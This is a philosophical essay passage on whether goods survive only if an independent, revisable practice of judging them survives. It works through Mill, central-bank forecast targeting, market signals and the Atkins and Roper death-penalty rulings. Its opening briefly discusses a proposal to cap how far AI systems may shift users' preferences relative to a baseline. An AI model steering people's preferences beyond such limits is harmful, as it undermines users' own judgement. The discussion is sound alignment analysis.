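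*Constructive Alignment* (2026) proposes limiting how much such systems may change people's preferences. It compares how a person's preferences develop under the system with how they would have developed under a baseline policy, and caps both the total difference and the difference at each step. This resembles the envelope whose contents depend on what would have happened if nobody had switched the machine on, except that it allows some influence.

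It also shares the envelope's weakness, since someone has to choose the baseline. *Constructive Alignment* suggests that the right comparison for a system that teaches may be a human tutor, because a good tutor changes what pupils care about and nobody would want a replacement that didn't. But one tutor might teach a pupil to love geometry, while another might leave her caring only about her marks. A system held close to the second tutor would stay within its limits while teaching her to care about the wrong thing.

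## Does preserving a value require preserving the way it is determined?

Anyone who says the second tutor taught the pupil to care about the wrong thing needs some way of judging what is worth caring about in geometry. If every teacher and examiner had also learned to care only about marks, nobody would object to what the second tutor taught. This suggests a value can survive only if some way of judging it survives too.

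Suppose a historian in the department has spent four years cataloguing the letters in a provincial archive. Her colleagues agree that the department should do good research, but this doesn't tell them whether the catalogue is an example of it. They have to read some of it, compare it with work they admire and argue about who might use it. If the university pays them for every project they grade outstanding, they may also think about the money. One can put the case for protecting their way of judging in five steps:

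1. A stated good, such as "good research", does not by itself settle new cases.
2. What the good comes to require therefore depends on a practice of judging, in which people compare cases, give reasons and correct one another.
3. Their judgements track the good only while they answer to what makes the cases good, and not to what a verdict earns someone.
4. Instrumentalised assessment breaks that link.
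5. The good is therefore preserved only if people preserve some practice of judging it that is not instrumentalised.

The first step is plausible for most of the goods people argue about. Nguyen follows Millgram, who holds that we do not derive the specific values we live by from an abstract idea such as happiness. In an example Nguyen takes from Jane Jacobs's writing on American cities, people in crowded cities avoid catching strangers' eyes or joining their conversations, because otherwise they would never have a moment to themselves. In a small town, the same reserve might seem cold. Residents of both places could say they believe in being good neighbours, but nobody could work out from those words whether to talk to a stranger on the stairs.

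Some goods require less judgment. Eliminating smallpox means reducing the number of infections to zero, and a doctor who finds a new case doesn't need to ask whether it is compatible with elimination. The argument has little force for goods like this, except that the counting must be honest.

### Mill on dead beliefs

The philosopher John Stuart Mill, in *On Liberty* (1859), argued that people who never hear a belief disputed come to hold it as a "dead dogma". They forget the reasons for it, and then much of what it means. His main example was Christianity. He wrote that Christians regarded the precepts of the New Testament as sacred, but hardly one in a thousand judged his own conduct by them. The rest judged it by the customs of their nation, class or church. Nguyen would call this application capture, with custom in the place of the step count.

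Mill thought that doctrines peculiar to one sect stayed alive longer than those all churches shared, partly because members of the sect had to defend them more often. He wrote that a doctrine's teachers and learners "go to sleep at their post" when nobody attacks it any more.

Mill's example has another possible explanation. Someone who refuses to give his coat to a beggar may understand what his religion asks of him and not want to do it. Feeling uneasy would be one sign that he still understands the precept and is failing to live up to it. If it never occurs to him that the precept has anything to do with coats, Mill's diagnosis fits better.

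The law school rankings may have had a similar effect without anyone suppressing discussion. According to the research Nguyen draws on, applicants used to choose a school by visiting, talking to people and reading about its mission. Because the missions differed, choosing a school often made applicants think about what kind of lawyer they wanted to be. An applicant who picks the highest-ranked school that admits her can still say she wants a good legal education, but she has less occasion to ask what a good legal education is.

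Mill thought a truth could stay alive after everyone had accepted it. He expected the number of undisputed truths to grow as people learned more, and he welcomed this. But he thought people would lose a useful aid to understanding when dispute ended, and he wanted teachers to find a substitute, such as the questioning in Plato's dialogues. So even for Mill, one way of keeping a belief alive can replace another. Discussion may not always be necessary. A cabinetmaker who has never argued about joints may recognise a bad one by touch, and an apprentice can learn to do so by working beside her.

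Another argument in the same chapter of *On Liberty* bears more directly on rewards. Some people wanted to shield certain beliefs from criticism because they were useful to society, whether or not they were true. Mill answered that the usefulness of an opinion is itself a matter of opinion, and needs as much discussion as the opinion itself. One could give a similar answer to a dean who says it doesn't matter whether the panel's grades track good research, as long as they bring in money. Someone still has to judge whether what the university buys with the money is worth having. If people also make that judgement for the rewards it brings them, the dean faces the same problem again.

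### Forecasts that policy follows

A judgement can also become less useful because someone acts on it, even if the people who make it are honest. Central banks face this problem when they try to learn about inflation from private forecasters. A bank might adjust its policy until the forecasters predict exactly the inflation it wants. Bernanke and Woodford (1997), in *Inflation Forecasts and Monetary Policy*, showed that a strict version of this policy is typically inconsistent with a rational expectations equilibrium, in which everyone makes the best forecasts they can, given how everyone else behaves. If forecasters expected the policy to work, they would always predict inflation on target, and the bank could not learn from their forecasts what it had to correct.

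Woodford (1994), in *Nonstandard Indicators for Monetary Policy*, had already set out a simple version of the problem. Suppose that

inflation = s + u + an unpredictable error,

where inflation means the amount above target, s is a pressure that only the forecaster can see, and u is the effect of the bank's policy. The bank sees only the forecast, f, and responds by setting u = −λf, where λ is the strength of its response. A forecaster who knows this rule should predict f = s/(1 + λ). The table shows what happens, leaving the error aside, if the pressure would push inflation 6 points above target.

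| Strength of response (λ) | Forecast | Bank's correction | Resulting inflation above target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| 1 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 4.5 | 1.5 |
| 99 | 0.06 | 5.94 | 0.06 |

When λ is 1, the forecast is half the pressure, so the bank would do better to raise λ to 2. But once λ is 2, the forecast is only a third of the pressure, so the bank should raise λ to 3, and so on without end. A very strong response brings inflation close to the target, but it also makes the economy depend on tiny movements in the forecast. With λ at 99, a forecasting error of a tenth of a point would change the bank's policy by almost 10 points.

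In this model, a bank that knows λ can always multiply the forecast back up to find s, so the forecast never becomes completely uninformative. It would lose all its information only if it never moved, as perfect success would require. A bank that can see s directly avoids this difficulty, because it can set u to −s and leave only the unpredictable error. Bernanke and Woodford similarly concluded that private forecasts may help a central bank, but that the bank must ultimately rely on its own explicit model of the economy.

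Woolsey (2011), in *Bernanke and Woodford on Targeting the Forecast*, objects that nobody, including the bank, has the true model or all the information, so a bank should give some weight to forecasters who disagree with it. This seems sensible and is compatible with the main result, which rules out simply following the forecasters but allows the bank to consider their views.

Bernanke and Woodford's result supports the point that people who act on someone else's judgement of a good also need their own way of finding out about it. It doesn't show that rewards corrupt judgement, which is the claim in the fourth step. The forecasters here want only to be accurate, so their assessment is not instrumentalised.

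Morris and Shin describe a related danger in *Central Bank Transparency and the Signal Value of Prices* (2005). A central bank looks to markets for information about the economy, but it also tries to shape what markets expect. The better it succeeds, the more it will see "merely its own reflection". For example, the US Federal Reserve was already publishing weekly money supply figures when it began to emphasise money supply growth in October 1979. Over the next three years, the variance of the change in a key short-term interest rate around each announcement was more than thirty times what it had been. Traders were reacting largely because they knew that the Federal Reserve was watching the figures.

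A judgement can also look useless because people are using it well. If Woodford's bank saw s and corrected for it exactly, a statistician would find no relation between s and later inflation. The statistician might then advise the bank to stop monitoring s, and if the bank did, inflation would get out of control. Similarly, the papers that colleagues criticise most severely in the department's seminar may turn out no worse than the others, because their authors took the criticism seriously. A head who compared the criticisms with the published papers might conclude that the colleagues could not recognise good research.

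### What the realist can grant

A realist about value thinks that what is good does not depend on what anyone thinks or feels about it. If officials took bribes to certify dirty water as safe, the water would still make children ill, and that would still be bad. On this view, the argument goes wrong at the second step, because what health requires does not depend on a practice of judging, even though people's beliefs about it do.

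The realist is right that the argument conflates the two, but we can repair it by concluding instead that people will lose their ability to recognise and pursue the good if every way of judging it becomes instrumentalised. A realist can accept that. The officials' town would have no reliable way to get clean water. It might get clean water by luck for a while, but nobody would know when the water stopped being clean.

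The value itself may be at risk if it is response-dependent and we do not rigidify it. If a procedure wholly constitutes a good, preserving the good requires keeping that procedure or an equivalent one. The five steps are too general to show which goods are like this. To conclude that good research itself would cease to exist, and not just people's ability to recognise it, one needs a theory of what makes research good.

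### Interested witnesses and traders

The third step seems to imply that only disinterested people can judge well, but courts regularly hear from people with a great deal at stake. After a man was robbed and killed in Virginia in 1996, Daryl Atkins and William Jones each testified that the other had fired the gun. The prosecution had let Jones plead guilty to a lesser charge in return for his testimony, so he could not face the death penalty. In *Atkins v. Virginia* (2002), the U.S. Supreme Court described Jones's account as more coherent and credible than Atkins's, and said the jury had evidently believed it.

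Both witnesses had an overwhelming interest in the verdict, but the jurors, as far as anyone knows, had none. A trial need not be an instrumentalised assessment, even if rewards shape nearly everything the jury hears. The jurors know what each witness stands to gain, and the other side's lawyers can question him. This protection is imperfect. Atkins badly damaged his credibility by contradicting what he had told the police when they arrested him. Jones had declined to make a statement at that stage, so nobody had an earlier account to compare with his testimony.

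Markets go further, because the interested parties produce the verdict themselves. *Market-Based Corrective Actions* (Bond, Goldstein and Prescott, 2009) cites a well-known finding by the economist Richard Roll, suggesting that the price of orange juice futures predicts the weather better than America's National Weather Service. Traders who expect a frost buy futures hoping to profit, and their trades reveal what they know. Their self-interest is harmless here because they can't change the weather and will soon find out who was right, whereas no such event settles whether a catalogue of letters was worth making.

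Prices are harder to interpret when they affect what they are supposed to predict. Suppose a company would be worth £90 million under a mediocre chief executive, whom the directors should keep, and £60 million under a bad one. Replacing the bad one would raise the company's value to £90 million. If investors know that the chief executive is bad and expect the directors to replace him, they will value the company at £90 million, just as they would if he were mediocre. Directors who rely only on the share price therefore cannot tell whether to replace him.

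Bond and colleagues found that directors can solve this problem if their own information is fairly precise. If it is less precise, they may misread the price and intervene too often or too rarely. If it is poor, they cannot learn what they need from the market at all, even though the investors in the model know everything about the state of the company. The directors need some independent knowledge to make use of other people's judgement, however good that judgement is.

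Investors may also stop revealing what they know. *Using Market Prices as a Guide for Government Intervention* (Bond and Goldstein, 2009) argues that speculators may have less incentive to trade on their information when a government responds to prices by correcting the underlying problem. For example, someone who discovers that a bank is in trouble could normally profit by betting against its shares. If a falling price would prompt a rescue, the bet is worth less, and finding out about the trouble may not be worth the effort.

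The third step therefore needs a small change. Judgements can track a good even when many of the people involved want something else, as long as the verdict depends on something other than their wishes. The fourth step is also too strong, because rewards usually weaken the link between a verdict and the good without breaking it. For example, some of Kentucky's gain in mathematics seems to have been real, but nobody could have known how much without a second test. Even a partial distortion gives people a reason to keep another way of judging.

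### Cruel and unusual punishments

The Eighth Amendment to the American constitution, adopted in 1791, forbids "cruel and unusual punishments". Its wording hasn't changed, but judges have had to decide whether it forbids punishments that nobody objected to at the time. One approach is to go by what people considered cruel in 1791. Chief Justice Earl Warren took another in 1958, when he wrote that the amendment takes its meaning from "the evolving standards of decency that mark the progress of a maturing society".

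Atkins's case depended partly on this choice. A jury sentenced him to death, although a psychologist testified that he had an IQ of 59 and a mild intellectual disability. (The court's opinion uses the older term "mentally retarded".) In his dissent, Justice Antonin Scalia wrote that eighteenth-century law excused only those it called "idiots". A legal manual first published in 1534 defined an idiot as someone who could not count twenty pence, name his parents or say how old he was. The law allowed people with milder disabilities, like Atkins's, to be hanged.

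Preserving this way of determining what is cruel would also preserve its mistakes. The Death Penalty Information Center's *Supreme Court Bans Execution of Juvenile Offenders* quotes a later opinion by Justice John Paul Stevens, who wrote that if the amendment's meaning had been frozen at the start, it would not prevent the execution of seven-year-olds today. Scalia thought elected legislatures, not judges, should decide which penalties to abolish, and he was not recommending any such execution. So the justices disagreed about who should decide as well as about what is cruel.

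Six of the nine justices voted to forbid the execution of people like Atkins. They needed evidence of present standards of decency, and the court's precedents treated state laws as the clearest and most reliable kind. In 1989 only two states with the death penalty had exempted people with intellectual disabilities, and the court had found no national consensus. By 2002, 18 had. The majority put less weight on this number than on the direction of change, since states kept adopting the exemption and none had withdrawn it.

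Using state laws in this way has one advantage. As the majority pointed out, laws against crime are far more popular than laws that protect violent criminals. A legislator who voted to spare murderers probably had little to gain, so the vote is better evidence of moral conviction than most votes.

The count was still open to dispute. Scalia observed that 18 was less than half of the 38 states with the death penalty. Eleven of the 18 had exempted only future cases, so people already on death row could still be executed. He argued that a state that truly found such executions abhorrent would have stopped them all, and only seven had. He was also unimpressed by the direction of change, because every state with the death penalty had allowed these executions fourteen years earlier and the laws could hardly have changed in any other direction.

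Opinion polls were no easier to interpret. Chief Justice William Rehnquist, who also dissented, complained that nobody had established whether the polls were conducted properly, and he listed their questions in an appendix. In one national survey from 1999, 58 per cent favoured a ban on executing people with intellectual disabilities, and 72 per cent said that as jurors they would be less likely to support a death sentence for a defendant with a serious mental impairment. The results do mostly lean in the same direction, whatever the exact wording.

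Three years later, the U.S. Supreme Court's *Roper v. Simmons* (2005) forbade the execution of people who were under 18 at the time of their crime. This time the majority counted 30 states on its side, 18 that had the death penalty but exempted juveniles and 12 that had no death penalty. According to the Death Penalty Information Center's *Featured Supreme Court Opinions*, Scalia objected to including those 12. Without them the figure was again 18 of 38, or 47 per cent, and with them 30 of 50, or 60 per cent. Both counts make sense. A state that executes nobody evidently rejects the execution of juveniles, but it has not decided whether juveniles deserve more leniency than adults. The statistics cannot determine which of these questions is relevant under the amendment.

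### When the court sees its own reflection

The U.S. Supreme Court majority in Atkins's case also relied on how rarely states executed people with intellectual disabilities. Scalia doubted that these executions were so rare, but he gave a reason why they might be. Since 1989 the court had required states to let juries treat such a disability as grounds for a lighter sentence. One would therefore expect few of these executions even if most Americans approved of them in the worst cases. The court was in a similar position to the central bank that looks at markets and sees the effects of its own policy.

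Scalia also quoted a warning from Justice Sandra Day O'Connor in an earlier case. By 1972, American states had been abolishing or restricting the death penalty for decades, and there had been no executions for several years. A court might reasonably, but wrongly, have concluded that the country had rejected capital punishment. If it had declared capital punishment unconstitutional for that reason, the mistake would have been, in O'Connor's words, "frozen into constitutional law", and legislatures would probably have been unable to bring the death penalty back.

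A ruling of this kind removes much of the evidence that could show it to be mistaken, because once the court has forbidden a punishment everywhere, a state's laws and verdicts can no longer show that its people have changed their minds. O'Connor nevertheless voted with the majority in Atkins's case, but she dissented in the case about juveniles, where states had been changing their laws more slowly.

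As a second check, the majority asked whether the justices themselves had any reason to disagree with the states. They found none, reasoning that people with intellectual disabilities often know right from wrong but are less able to control impulses, reason about consequences and learn from experience, and so are less to blame than most murderers. Scalia called it breathtakingly arrogant for the justices to rely on their own judgement. In 1989, four of the justices who upheld the execution of some juveniles had emphatically refused to do so. But justices had used their own judgement in decisions before 1989, and the majorities in 2002 and 2005 did so again. Someone who wanted to preserve the court's way of determining what is cruel would therefore first have to choose which period's method to preserve.

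The second check matters because a count of laws measures only what people accept. If thirty states brought back flogging, the count would support allowing it. Warren's phrase about a maturing society implies that standards improve, but counting laws does not ensure that they do. The justices' own judgement could, in principle, stop the court from approving a cruel punishment because many states had adopted it, but the justices are nine lawyers who may be no wiser than the public.

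### A diagnosis with a life at stake

Before 2002, a jury could weigh a defendant's disability against the brutality of the crime, but after that a diagnosis was enough to rule out a death sentence. The majority had reasons to distrust the older practice. Defendants with intellectual disabilities may confess to things they did not do, give their lawyers little help and make a poor impression in court, where jurors can mistake their manner for a lack of remorse. Evidence of a disability could also count against them if the jury took it as a sign that they would be dangerous in future.

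The new rule replaced this judgement with something closer to a measure, which immediately became a target. Scalia thought defendants could easily fake the symptoms. A defendant who pretends to be insane risks confinement in a mental hospital, but one who pretends to have an intellectual disability risks nothing. Even before the court ruled, death row prisoners who had never mentioned a disability in earlier appeals were claiming to have one.

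The clinical definitions offer some protection that Scalia did not discuss, because they require the disability to have appeared before the age of 18. School reports and childhood tests usually date from before the crime, when nobody had a reason to fake a low score to escape execution. For example, Jerome Bowden, whom Georgia executed in 1986, was diagnosed at 14. Evidence like this is valuable for the same reason people in Chicago trusted the census more than the vote. But records can be missing or ambiguous. In Atkins's case, the state's expert attributed his terrible school results to a lack of effort.

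### Keeping these means or keeping some check

The five steps show at most that people need some practice for judging what is good, one that rewards have not taken over. They do not show that people must keep the particular practice they use now, since a new one might do as well or better. Nguyen's tailoring argument has the same limit. It gives people a reason to keep noticing when a value suits them badly, but not to keep noticing it in any particular way.

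The history of punishment also counts against the strong conclusion. Asking whether a man can count twenty pence is a bad way to judge how much he is to blame for a murder, and people made progress partly by giving it up. The old law already excused those who lacked the understanding to be responsible for what they did, and later evidence showed that understanding and self-control come in degrees. Someone who accepted the reason for the old test therefore had a reason to want a better one, so a defender of the old test could not dismiss the change as progress only by the standards of the people who replaced it.

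Scalia accepted that there were degrees, and concluded that a jury should weigh them in each case. The shared reason did not settle what should replace the old test, but it let both sides respond to each other's arguments about the replacement.

This suggests that changing methods requires some continuity. If the department wanted to replace its seminar with outside reviewers, it would be wise to have both judge the same work for a few years. Where they disagreed, members could reread the papers and ask who had missed something. They could not do this if the seminar had closed ten years earlier, or if its members had long been judging papers by the income they brought in. People can sometimes revive an abandoned practice, as seismologists did with scales of earthquake intensity, but it helps if someone has kept the records or still remembers how to use them.

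A weaker conclusion survives these objections. To preserve a good that takes judgement to recognise, people need to keep some independent check on it that has its own access to the good and that they can revise.

A check is independent if its verdicts don't depend on what the people under assessment, or those who assess them, stand to gain. Pollution auditors in Gujarat became more honest under a system in which the plants no longer chose or paid them. A check must also be well informed. An impartial judge who knows nothing about history can only count the historian's publications or ask other people what they think of her catalogue. Like the directors who look only at the share price, such a judge can't tell when other people's verdicts have become misleading. Even an independent, well-informed check may rest on a mistake, so people must be able to correct it.

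Not every assessment has to meet this standard. A department can keep using its publication count for routine decisions if some of its members still read one another's work and can say when the count is wrong. The people who do this checking can change over time. But if everyone who could recognise good research retired in the same year, the department might keep its count, its panel and its stated aims with no way to tell whether they still had anything to do with research.

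### Revision and steering

The requirements conflict. Anyone who can correct a check can also manipulate it, as with the riggable processes that Armstrong and colleagues describe. But if nobody can change the check, any errors it started with will remain.

Both sides in Atkins's case could claim to be guarding against steering. Scalia feared that the justices would write their own moral opinions into the constitution, and a standard fixed in 1791 leaves them less room to do so. The majority might have replied that a state that wants to execute someone should not alone decide whether doing so is cruel. Each side's preferred method limits one group's influence by increasing another's. Legislatures can easily correct a bad law, but they answer to voters, few of whom expect to face execution. A constitutional ruling protects an unpopular minority from those voters, but only the court or a constitutional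 amendment can undo it.

One can reduce the conflict by separating the power to propose a change from the power to approve it, as the law often does with charitable trusts. It also helps to delay a change until after the case that prompted it. If the department's panel decides that catalogues should count as research, it could apply the new rule from next year, so that nobody can win this year's argument by rewriting the standard. Members can also require the panel to publish its reasons and to grade a few old projects under both rules, which would show who gains from the change. But each safeguard also slows down good corrections, and a delay of a few years could be fatal for someone on death row under a mistaken rule.

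The U.S. Supreme Court forbade the execution of people with intellectual disabilities throughout the country, but left the states to develop ways of enforcing the ban, and noted that their definitions of disability were not identical. Kansas already had an unusually narrow definition, which apparently protected only people with severe disabilities. Leaving the definition to the states let them update it as doctors learned more, but also let them narrow it to keep executing people like Atkins.
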